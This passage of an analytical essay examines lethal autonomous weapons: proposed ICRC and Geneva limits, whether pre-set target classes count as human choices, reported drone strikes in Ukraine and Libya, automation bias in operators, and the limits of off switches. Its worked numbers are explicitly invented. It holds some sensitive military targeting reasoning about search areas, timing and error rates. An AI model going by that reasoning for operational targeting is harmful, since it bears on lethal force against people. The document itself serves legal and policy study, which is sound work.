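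These are good objections to a single number for every weapon, but they are much weaker against a limit that the commander chooses for each mission. She could allow the drone three attacks and require authorisation for a fourth, while a ship's crew could set a far higher number for a gun that fires only at missiles.

The rule that no civilians may be present would have much greater drawbacks. The ICRC finds the legal problems hardest in cities, where soldiers and civilians are close together, and an army that accepted its rule would have to use other weapons there. Those might be less accurate or put more of its own soldiers in danger. If autonomous weapons eventually distinguish targets better than soldiers do, as General Deverell suggested they might, some civilians could die because of the rule.

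The ICRC answers that its restrictions on targets are "grounded in present practice", and most autonomous weapons already operate away from civilians. That shows armed forces can accept strict limits when they defend ships or attack radars. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept them for drones that hunt vehicles on land, where they would gain more from looser limits. The ICRC accepts that timing matters, and points out that the most successful bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, came before anyone had used the weapons on the battlefield.

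### Whether the limits add anything to existing law

Israel told the September meeting that current IHL is sufficient to regulate any weapon with autonomous capabilities. Others could add that a new treaty need not repeat limits that already follow from IHL, and that governments content with the present law have no obligation to accept limits that don't.

The first half of this objection applies to the duty to control a weapon's effects, because the ICRC says that duty is not a new rule. But governments disagree about what the existing rules require of people who use autonomous weapons, as the dispute over "control and human judgement" shows, and an agreed text would settle some of those disagreements. According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland argued that the CCW exists because general principles need to be spelled out as new weapons emerge.

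The ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature go beyond existing law, which lets armed forces attack enemy soldiers who are able to fight, and a hotel if its use by troops makes it a military objective. The ICRC proposed both provisions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL, and thought their absence significantly undermined the draft. Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit weapons that target people but was willing to leave this to later negotiations. The campaign group Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, calls such a ban critical for protecting civilians but doubts that states will add it soon.

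The history of landmines suggests that specific rules can matter even when general ones already apply. States agreed to restrict mines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, requiring fencing and monitoring and limiting how long some mines could stay active. Most governments still thought this inadequate for mines that a person sets off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those altogether. States agreed to all these rules even though indiscriminate attacks were already illegal. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is more exact. According to the ICRC, it exempts certain weapons only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each able to detect and engage a single target and to destroy and deactivate itself. The ICRC has proposed no comparable figures for the area, duration or number of attacks of an autonomous weapon, so a government could still describe a two-day search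 of a province as limited.

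## Whether a target chosen in advance is still a human choice when the weapon strikes

A commander who says she set the target may mean one of three things. She may have named one object, such as a tank parked behind a certain barn. She may have named a specific group, such as six tanks that a reconnaissance team watched leave a depot that morning. Or she may have described a class, such as armoured vehicles, and left the weapon to find its members. The claim that human-set targets are enough is much easier to defend for the single tank than for the class.

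### Objects, groups and classes

If the target is a single object, people can check the thing the weapon will hit. For example, they can study pictures of a tank or find out who lives next to a barn. If the target is a group, they can count the members and check at least some of them. If it is a class, they can check only the description, because nobody knows yet which vehicles will match it, or whether any will.

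Most of the AI in attack drones over Ukraine still works with single objects. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that machine vision has been used on a large scale only in the last stage of an attack, when the drone locks onto a target that an operator has already chosen. The software then steers the drone to that target, roughly as the microphones steered the Wren torpedo.

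Choosing a class of targets is different from choosing a specific target. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes an "envelope" of time and space in which the weapon operates without any person taking part. The commander chooses the limits of the envelope and the target profile, but which objects the weapon strikes depends on what is in the area.

These distinctions can blur in practice. A commander may send the drone into a walled compound where she has counted four tanks and nothing else. She has described a class, but she knows its members as well as if she had named a group. Conversely, a named convoy may scatter into a town, and a drone sent after it may then have little more than the general appearance of a tank by which to identify its targets.

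### What the Geneva definition settles

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces how the GGE on LAWS changed its treatment of human-set targets several times in a year. In September 2025 delegates discussed wording that kept a weapon in the autonomous category even if an operator had set the actual targets. The December 2025 text was narrower. It kept a weapon in the category when an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)", but didn't mention an operator who picks the target itself. The March 2026 draft excluded attacks in which people choose the specific target, and by June the exclusion also covered groups of targets.

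A few hours before the experts adopted their report, the chair put on record that the exemption for groups covers a particular formation, but not a class of targets from which the weapon picks. This prevents a government from treating "all armoured vehicles in the valley" as an exempt group. According to the United Nations transcript, the exclusion covers a "specific group of targets" only if the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the group. No delegation challenged this reading at that meeting.

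The word "themselves" will matter more as armed forces use software to propose targets. If a program lists forty vehicles and an officer approves the list in a minute, it is debatable whether she determined the group. Sari reports a related worry that a weapon could be kept out of the category by a person who merely rubber-stamps a machine's proposals. In his post for EJIL: Talk!, he adds that the adopted definition covers components that simply operate together. The sensor that finds a target, the program that validates it and the weapon that strikes it may therefore change from one attack to the next, which would make it harder to establish who determined what.

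The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with in den Bosch's statement that the definition depends on what a weapon is capable of. The same drone could attack a named formation one day and search for a class of targets the next. Its capabilities would be the same, but the exclusion seems to cover only the first attack.

All this settles what counts as an autonomous weapon, but not whether people were adequately involved in using it. Under the December rule, a government can't deny that a weapon is autonomous merely because people wrote the target profile. But the rule is only a definition, so it doesn't establish whether writing the profile was enough human involvement, and critics are wrong to cite it as proof that it wasn't.

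### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how a fixed instruction can lead to very different results.

Suppose a commander sends several drones to attack military vehicles in a marked area that holds 20 of them and 400 civilian vehicles. The software recognises 95% of the military vehicles and mistakes 2% of the civilian ones for military vehicles. If the drones examine every vehicle once, they will on average identify 27 vehicles as military, 8 of which are civilian. About 30% of the identifications are therefore wrong, despite the 2% error rate, because the area holds 20 times as many civilian vehicles as military ones.

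Now suppose that 15 of the military vehicles drive away before the drones arrive. The software still matches 8 civilian vehicles, but on average it finds fewer than 5 military ones, so about 63% of the matches are wrong. The commander's instruction hasn't changed, and the software works as well as before. If a single drone comes across the vehicles in random order and destroys itself on its first match, these percentages are roughly the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle.

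Searching a smaller area can change the result greatly. The table also includes a search limited to a depot and its access road, where the commander expects 15 military and 30 civilian vehicles.

| Search | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, as expected | 20 | 400 | 19 | 8 | 30% |
| Whole area, after 15 military vehicles leave | 5 | 400 | 4.75 | 8 | 63% |
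| Depot and road, as expected | 15 | 30 | 14.25 | 0.6 | 4% |
| Depot and road, after 12 military vehicles leave | 3 | 30 | 2.85 | 0.6 | 17% |

The commander gives up about five military targets by searching only around the depot, but she avoids more than 90% of the expected mistakes. Her plan is also less fragile, because the expected number of wrong matches stays below one even if most of the military vehicles leave.

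Time limits also help. If the military vehicles will leave three hours after launch, drones that stop searching after two hours avoid the worse odds after the vehicles leave. A shorter search also gives the drones fewer chances to misidentify each civilian vehicle. If they passed over the whole area five times, and the errors on each pass were independent, nearly 10% of the civilian vehicles would match at least once, which is about 38 vehicles instead of 8. But a tractor that looks like a gun carrier on one pass will probably look like one on the next, so the errors would be partly correlated and the true number would be between 8 and 38.

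Limiting the number of attacks reduces the damage but not the share of attacks expected to hit civilian vehicles. Five attacks across the whole area would hit one or two civilian vehicles if the commander's expectations were right, and about three if most of the military vehicles had left. Engineers can lower that share by raising the software's confidence threshold. If the software found 80% of the military vehicles and mistook 0.2% of the civilian ones for military, the original search would produce 16 correct matches and 0.8 wrong ones, so about 5% of the matches would be wrong.

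According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the duty of distinction limits when, where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The example fits that view, since the same software is wrong 4% of the time in one place and 63% in another. But a commander who relies on this argument needs error rates from tests in similar conditions, an estimate of the civilian traffic, and some reason to expect that the mix of vehicles will stay the same until the search ends.

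### What the commander has chosen

The commander has arguably chosen the 19 military vehicles. If a manager tells a guard to turn away everyone without a pass, she has decided what will happen to each of those people, even though she doesn't know who they will be. In the same general sense, the commander has decided to attack each military vehicle in the area.

That reasoning doesn't extend to the eight civilian vehicles, which don't fit her description and which she would have refused to attack if asked. At most she accepted a risk that the drones would hit some civilian vehicles, and she did so knowingly only if she had a rough idea of the error rate and the traffic. Once the 15 military vehicles have left, the odds she accepted no longer apply to the search.

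The law on verifying targets also applies to the particular object. Sari supports this reading with judgments of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals judges did not accept that the character of a zone made attacks there lawful, and looked instead at who was targeted in specific incidents. In the Strugar case, the trial judges looked for credible intelligence that the shelled part of Dubrovnik's Old Town was a military target, and found none. By the same reasoning, a commander could not defend a strike on a bus by showing that the area was full of tanks. But those cases concerned people using ordinary weapons, so they are an imperfect guide to how a court would treat a machine's error.

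Sari also argues that people can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after they have established that the target is military. He concludes that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment when the drone takes off if the target hasn't been fully verified by then. Governments that defend judgment before launch would reply that the law requires weighing only expected effects. Their reply is more convincing for the search around the depot than for the whole area, where the commander's expectations could be badly out of date by the time of the strike.

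### Reported cases from Ukraine and Libya

A Ukrainian test in 2024 seems to have stretched the idea of a human-set target close to its limit. New Scientist reported the test on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Ten drones flew to the front near Chasiv Yar, cut their communications link and used onboard AI to search for targets, as Gerald Mako recounts in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). The drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead" (quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*). At least two soldiers were killed, according to Castellanos-Jankiewicz's *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026).

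The account depends on Kokhanovskyy, who has an interest in showing what such drones can do. He gave it at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test.

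If his description is accurate, people chose little more than the area. The order could still have been defensible if only enemy soldiers were there, and a contested stretch of the front was a relatively favourable place for it because it probably held few civilians. But the drones sent back no video, so the people who launched them could not watch what each one attacked, and the test is weak evidence of how the software would perform among civilians.

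In an earlier case, in Libya in March 2020, one side reportedly used Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating forces. A United Nations panel of experts said the weapon had a "fire, forget and find" capability, but Sari points out that the panel's account does not establish that the munitions carried out the earlier stages of targeting, such as validating a target, on board.

There is more physical evidence about a Russian attack on a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times that an autonomous drone was responsible, according to Meduza. It was flying in a group of about six that had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that transmitted no radio signals. The investigators found a small Nvidia computer, examined the images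 of terrain stored on it, and said its code showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to attack. Much of this comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia, but the reporters did see the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia identified the computers from their photographs, as The Insider reports.

Operators had apparently sent the drone to that petrol station to find propane tanks by itself. The Insider reports that it failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there. On this account, the drone never reached the tanks, so the deaths can't be counted as a recognition error, and the attack is almost no evidence of how reliably the drone could have recognised them.

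Castellanos-Jankiewicz concludes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". They did not select the people who died, but this description understates how much they had decided. They chose one site and left the drone to choose among the tanks there. A government might even argue that its personnel had determined a specific group of targets, the tanks at a single station, which would put the attack outside the Geneva definition. That argument would depend on whether the operators had identified those tanks or had only told the drone to look for tanks.

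The choice of site may also have been unlawful. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use or purpose makes it a military objective, and neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a military use of this one. If it had none, the people who chose it were at fault, and a drone with better recognition would have carried out their unlawful choice more reliably.

Better evidence may come from further use. Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets, according to Meduza. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the Crimean attacks. The accounts include no recognition error rate. To calculate one, investigators would need to know how many people or objects the drones examined as well as how many they attacked. Mako warns in Small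 Wars Journal that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. The computer from Zaporizhzhia shows that investigators can learn from wreckage what a drone was looking for, but they would still need a record of what its camera saw.

### Surrender, wounds and other changes of status

The software can match a vehicle correctly and still pick the wrong target. A lorry that carried soldiers to the front in the morning may carry wounded soldiers back in the afternoon. It looks the same from above, but the law now protects the people inside. In the invented example, suppose that 4 of the 19 military vehicles the drones match are carrying only wounded soldiers. The number of wrong targets then rises from 8 to 12 out of 27, or about 44%. Tests that only check whether the software recognises military vehicles would not reveal these 4 errors.

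Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes attacks on people in which the planners do not specify when and where the weapon will apply force, and nobody evaluates the sensor data before it does. The decision to attack a soldier therefore comes before events that may protect him, such as surrender or injury. As Kokhanovskyy describes the 2024 test, a soldier who wanted to surrender had nobody to surrender to, and the drones would have attacked wounded and armed men alike.

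Retreat makes the task harder for a machine. Soldiers who are retreating, as the forces in Libya reportedly were, are still lawful targets, but soldiers who are surrendering are not. Both may have stopped shooting, and they differ in what they intend and how they show it.

Additional Protocol I forbids attacking a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as out of the fight. This rule is hard to apply when nobody is watching the target. The more plausible reading is that a commander should consider beforehand whether people in the area might surrender and, if so, choose a weapon or method that can take account of it. If she could be excused because she never saw the surrender, an armed force could avoid the rule by arranging for nobody to watch.

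Naming a specific group of targets instead of a class doesn't help much. The crews of the six tanks from the depot could surrender while the drone is on its way, and the drone would still find exactly the tanks the commander named. The ICRC (2026) proposes limiting targets to military objectives by nature, which would exclude the lorry but still allow tanks, whose crews can surrender. In these cases, the time between a person's last look at the target and the strike matters more than how precise the target description is.

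### The comparison with human soldiers

Human soldiers also attack the wrong people, sometimes with the target in view. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes how the US Army Ranger platoon he led in Afghanistan did so in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

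Ramos still thinks people should make lethal decisions in close ground combat. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little they could misidentify. On a city street, he argues, a soldier has to infer whether a child crouching by the road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and software only compares patterns. His own case gives this argument mixed support, because several trained people agreed and were all wrong. Ramos says a system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he wanted the machine to inform his decision, not make it.

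The comparison also raises separate questions about accountability and civilian harm. Ramos made a mistaken choice about a particular location, and he immediately told his commander that it was his decision and his responsibility. In the example, nobody made any choice about the eight civilian vehicles. That difference matters for accountability, but it would be little comfort to civilians if the human soldiers made more mistakes.

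Anecdotes can't settle whether soldiers or machines make fewer mistakes. A useful trial would give both the same scenes, with the same sensors and time, and would include decoys, surrendering soldiers and wounded ones. It would report how often each attacked protected people and how often each missed real targets. The soldiers would need to be as tired and frightened as soldiers in combat, as far as ethics allow, because a rested volunteer at a desk doesn't represent Ramos's platoon well. Testing soldiers who have a machine's advice would also be useful, because an armed force may be able to use both.

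Such a trial would need roughly 2,300 independent civilian cases for the machines and as many for the soldiers to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 1% by the usual statistical standards. Researchers would then have to adjust the results for the place where the weapon will operate. A test in which half the vehicles are military would make the weapon's matches look far more reliable than they would be in the marked area, where only one vehicle in 21 is military.

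Trial results would still need to be checked against combat, where the enemy tries to deceive both soldiers and machines. Investigators would have to examine a random sample of strikes, including those nobody complained about, and compare them with attacks by humans in similar places. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would require targeting records, which could supply part of the evidence, especially if they also covered the vehicles and people that a weapon scanned but did not attack.

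## Whether a person with an off switch can stop a wrong attack in time

In the hypothetical search of the marked area, the drones on average mistake eight civilian vehicles for military ones. Someone watching the drones could in principle spare all eight by stopping each attack before it lands. But an attack will go ahead if she lacks a working link to the drone, information showing that the vehicle is civilian, enough time to judge it, or the willingness to overrule the machine.

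### How an off switch can fail

Armed forces build autonomous weapons partly because enemies can jam the signal between a drone and its operator. A drone that depends on that signal is useless when it is jammed, while one that recognises targets by itself can continue. An off switch depends on the same kind of signal, so it is least likely to work under jamming, when autonomy is most useful. The drones reportedly used near Chasiv Yar in 2024 and in Zaporizhzhia in 2026 had no link to an operator when they attacked.

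Designers decide whether a drone that loses contact flies home, disables itself or continues the mission. China told the Geneva experts in September 2026 that some small weapons deactivate automatically once disconnected, according to the United Nations transcript. Automatic deactivation protects civilians from a drone that its operator can no longer control. It also lets the enemy defeat the drone with a jammer, so an armed force that expects jamming has a reason to let the drone continue its mission, despite the greater risk to civilians.

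A good link is little help if it carries only the machine's conclusion. MIT Technology Review explained that the computers of the American Patriot air defence system classify the objects on their radar and show the results to the crew as icons. An operator who sees an object marked as hostile can't tell from the icon whether the classification is wrong. She needs an independent source, such as ordinary video, a second sensor or a list of friendly flights. Even video has limits, since a lorry full of wounded soldiers looks much like a lorry full of able-bodied ones.

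An operator with a working link and a clear picture of the attack may still accept the machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats it as the chief danger when soldiers and machines work together. Fear of blame may also discourage the operator from stopping an attack. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. Letting a drone hit the wrong vehicle is inaction, whereas calling off a strike on a real tank is an action that a commander may ask the operator to explain.

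Several small weaknesses can together let most wrong attacks through. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the link works in 90% of wrong attacks. When it works, the operator is looking at the right screen 80% of the time. When she is looking, she spots the mistake in time in 70% of cases, and when she spots it, she acts in 90%. She would stop only about 45% of the wrong attacks, and the drones would still hit four or five of the eight civilian vehicles.

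### How much time the operator has

The numbers in this example are also invented. A drone flying at 150 km/h covers about 42 metres a second. If it recognises its target at 500 metres, it will hit the target 12 seconds later.

The operator can't use all of that time. She has just under 10 seconds if the video takes half a second to reach her, her command takes another half second to reach the drone, and the drone can't pull out of its dive in the last 50 metres. In that time she has to notice the alert, find the vehicle in the picture, decide whether it is a tank or a tractor, and press the button.

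If she supervises ten such drones and they all recognise targets at the same moment, she has 1.2 seconds for each, before allowing for any delay. She may have time to press a button, but hardly enough to check each vehicle first.

Drones that set out together tend to reach the same column or village together, so the operator is likely to have many recognitions to check at once. If the drones found targets at random moments instead, ten recognitions at once would be rare. About 30% of recognitions would overlap with at least one other if each drone recognised something every ten minutes on average, and about 6% would if each did so once an hour.

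A designer or commander can give her more time:

| Arrangement | Seconds for one drone | Seconds each for ten at once |
|---|---|---|
| 150 km/h, recognition at 500 metres | 12 | 1.2 |
| 75 km/h, recognition at 500 metres | 24 | 2.4 |
| 150 km/h, recognition at 2 kilometres | 48 | 4.8 |
| 150 km/h, recognition at 500 metres, then one minute of circling | 72 | 7.2 |

Each arrangement has drawbacks. A slow or circling drone is easier to shoot down, and its target may drive away. Recognising a vehicle at two kilometres requires a better camera, and the operator may not see enough detail at that range to check the software's identification. An armed force could assign one operator to each drone but would lose much of the saving in staff that makes autonomous drones attractive. The usefulness of the off switch therefore depends largely on choices people make before launch.

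### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down an American and a British fighter during the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, killing three aircrew (Fox News, *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defense secretary, investigated why the system had attacked friendly aircraft even though the batteries had trained crews. The system had classified one fighter as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile.

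The board found several shortfalls rather than a single cause. The electronic system for telling friend from foe "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units shared little data, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board thought this design suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

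An off switch was hard for the crews to use well because they lacked independent information and had learned not to overrule the machine. These problems reinforce each other, because an operator who can't check an icon on the screen against another source has little reason to doubt it.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which reviewed human performance in these cases, put the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly forces at 18%. That matches two aircraft out of eleven engagements, with Iraqi missiles making up the other nine. Yet two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. Both figures can be right because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, much as civilian vehicles outnumber military ones in the marked area. The low rate per sortie also helps to explain why supervision is hard. A crew could go for weeks without seeing the system make a dangerous mistake,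 and then have to recognise one immediately.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make that possible. It did not regard the automation as a failure, and counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine incoming missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. The US Army claimed nine successes out of nine in *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004).

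The two shootdowns are strong evidence that a crew at the controls won't always stop a wrong attack, but they can't establish how often supervision fails in other weapons. The board acknowledged that it often lacked the data to identify exact causes, and its public summary doesn't cover how many seconds the crews had or whether anyone tried to stop a launch.

People can also wrongly overrule a machine that is correct. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An off switch could not have protected the passengers, because the crew themselves had decided to fire.

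### What experiments on automation bias can tell

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to a machine's advice, using a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants looked at the wings and tail of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested.

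In the study, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A short course might therefore make an operator more trusting than no course would, although the researchers compared different people and didn't train anyone.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, close to the time the drone operator has. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group.

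Those figures understate the risk because they include trials in which the AI was right. The researchers' statistical model estimates that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These rates probably overstate their distrust, because the researchers seem to have counted people who already agreed with the AI, and so had nothing to change, as rejecting its advice. The 516 cadet trials are almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which cadets received AI advice.

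It is unclear why the cadets did better. They had military training, but they also knew more about AI, took the survey three years later and were more likely to be men. The gap remained after the model adjusted for AI knowledge and sex, but other differences besides training could still explain it. The paper claims only that training appears to help.

A more basic limitation of the experiment is that doing nothing has the opposite effect with an off switch. Participants who did nothing kept their own answers, but an operator who does nothing lets the machine's choice stand. The reluctance to change their answers that protected cadets from bad advice could lead them to let a bad strike go ahead. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice. They could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine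 gave no warning. An operator who misses a wrong attack usually makes an error of omission. Participants also formed their own opinion before they saw the AI's, whereas an operator typically sees a vehicle that the software has already labelled as a target.

People may become worse at supervising a machine as it improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, in 8.5% of cases compared with 4.6%. An armed force will presumably tell its operators that their weapons have been extensively tested. Suppose a better drone made four wrong matches instead of eight, but the operator stopped only 20%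 of them instead of 45%. The number of wrong strikes would still fall from 4.4 to 3.2, but the drone's safety would depend more on its software than on its supervisor.

Other recent research on soldiers has focused on their attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Paul Lushenko on trust in AI within the US military, and earlier work on cadets, as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are cautious about its use and oversight. That is encouraging, but an officer who firmly believes in oversight can still fail to notice a tractor in a ten-second video.

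*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues from accidents with cars, airliners and air defences that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. The Geneva draft of December 2025 called on states to mitigate it "as much as possible" and to provide understandable interfaces. To test whether such measures are enough for a particular weapon, researchers would have to have operators watch several live feeds for hours, make wrong attacks rare, and let every attack proceed unless an operator stopped it. They would need to count both the wrong attacks that operators missed and the correct ones they stopped by mistake.

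### Singapore's objection

Singapore's delegate objected to the Irish proposal in September 2026, doubting that a person facing air threats only seconds away would have "the cognitive ability or the capacity to intervene meaningfully", according to the United Nations transcript.

This is a good argument against requiring a usable off switch on every weapon. If a ship can survive only by firing before anyone has time to think, a rule that guarantees that time would leave its crew undefended.

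The same argument counts equally against relying on an off switch, because the switch is not evidence that people control the shot if nobody can intervene meaningfully. A government can't consistently tell diplomats that intervention is impossible and tell its own parliament that the weapon is under control because the crew can intervene. Singapore did not make both claims. The American directive is more open to this objection, because it exempts some defensive weapons from senior review partly because operators supervise them. For the fastest of those weapons, the fact that they defend a particular place and fire only at equipment is probably more reassuring than the supervision.

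The Patriot cases suggest that the objection doesn't apply equally to all air defence. Automatic firing makes sense during a heavy missile attack but is much more dangerous when many friendly aircraft are flying. A commander may have hours to notice which situation she is in and change the settings, even if her crew has only seconds to judge each object. The Defense Science Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft, which protect pilots without requiring anyone to react at the last moment.

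The objection is even weaker for the drone over the marked area. In air defence, the deadline depends on how soon the incoming missile will hit. Nothing comparable forces a drone to attack a parked tank within 12 seconds of recognising it. That deadline results from the speed, camera and instructions that people chose for the drone.

### What the deactivation clause requires

A weapon could meet the deactivation measure in the Geneva drafts without an off switch. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS called for weapons that "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or" disable or destroy themselves, so a timer was enough.

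Even without the "or", the clause would not guarantee human control, since it doesn't specify who or what must be able to deactivate the weapon. It also concerns the weapon as a whole rather than a particular attack, which makes "timely" hard to interpret. Deactivation that takes a minute is prompt for a two-day search, but too slow to save a vehicle that the drone will hit in 12 seconds.

The chair's September draft dropped the self-acting mechanisms, which makes it harder to argue that a timer is enough. The argument is still possible, because a timer also deactivates a weapon and the draft didn't say that a person must do it. Sri Lanka told the meeting that timely deactivation requires real-time control, according to the United Nations transcript. That is a sensible view of what would make the measure effective, but the wording doesn't require real-time control.

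The adopted clause may differ from these drafts. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement on 5 September, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

For the clause to guarantee a working off switch, negotiators would have to name a person in it, refer to individual attacks and define "timely" relative to the moment of impact.

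### When an off switch still limits the harm

Defenders of the off switch can accept most of this and reply that the switch still matters for preventing further attacks after one that nobody could have stopped. The United Arab Emirates made a related point in September, calling timely deactivation an important guarantee in case a weapon departs from its task or from legal requirements.

The reply is convincing for long missions with many separate attacks. Suppose the drones make their eight wrong strikes five minutes apart, and after the second the operator realises that the software is mistaking tractors for gun carriers. She has minutes to decide, and can save the other six vehicles by recalling the remaining drones. Unlike a timer, an operator with a link to the drones can also respond if a ceasefire begins, if refugees enter the area or if a fault carries a drone across its boundary.

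An off switch can prevent further wrong attacks only if the operator learns about the problem. The drones in the 2024 test sent back no video, so a link that carried only a stop command would not have let their operators detect a mistake. The switch also has to be independent of whatever has gone wrong, because a software fault that disables the receiver also disables the switch. Even a working switch can't help if there is no later attack to prevent, as when eight drones all strike at the same moment.

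Switching off a weapon can also do harm, especially if the weapon defends people. Commanders could have prevented the April 2003 Patriot shootdown by shutting down every battery after the one in March, but that would have left coalition troops exposed to Iraqi missiles. Calling back a drone that is hunting tanks usually does much less harm, so its operator can stop it on weaker evidence of a mistake.

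A timer is most useful as a backup for when the link fails. A commander could set the drone to disable itself after ten minutes without contact. At 150 km/h, it could still fly 25 kilometres in that time and attack anything along the way that matched its target profile. The commander would therefore have to choose the area as if nobody could call the drone back.

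## Whether the standard restrains the development of weapons

Engineers and officials decide most of what an operator can do with a drone, often years before anyone launches it. Critics say the standard puts hardly any pressure on these engineers and officials. This criticism takes several forms, some much better than others.

### Whether "appropriate" has a minimum

The most common complaint is that "appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgment. Soon after the Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is, or who will determine it. That spring Tom Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told the Lords committee that the American wording is "ambiguous and possibly elastic". Article 36 had raised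 a similar point in 2013, when it asked the British government to explain what human control would mean in an individual attack. According to Tan, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment.

Defenders can reply that IHL also uses vague words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm to civilians, yet few people conclude that it restrains nobody. The comparison only partly supports the standard, because "feasible" applies to a definite task, such as checking that a target is military. A lawyer can therefore ask which checks a commander could have made and whether she made them. The directive doesn't specify what the "appropriate" judgment must be about, beyond the use of force in general. Governments and courts have also argued about feasibility for decades, which has made the word's meaning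 somewhat clearer. The meaning of "appropriate" could become clearer in the same way, but only if governments publish how they apply it.

The standard may already set a minimal requirement. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, interprets the American phrase as requiring a person to consider the conditions in which the weapon will be used before choosing to launch it. After that, the weapon can act by itself. Under this interpretation, a commander who released the drone without finding out what was in the marked area would not meet the standard. But a single assessment could cover a two-day search of a province, and the requirement is the researchers' own interpretation of a directive that never states it explicitly.

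A fixed minimum could also do harm. If a person had to approve every target, a ship's crew could no longer use the Phalanx gun in its automatic mode, in which, according to Watts, it can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. This is a convincing argument against one minimum for all weapons, but a much less convincing one against separate minimums for separate classes of weapon. Even Human Rights Watch and the clinic allowed that an exception for defences that fire only at equipment "may be legitimate". American diplomats explained in 2018 why a single level of judgment would not suit every weapon, but not why the Pentagon could not publish one level for anti-missile guns and another for drones that hunt vehicles.

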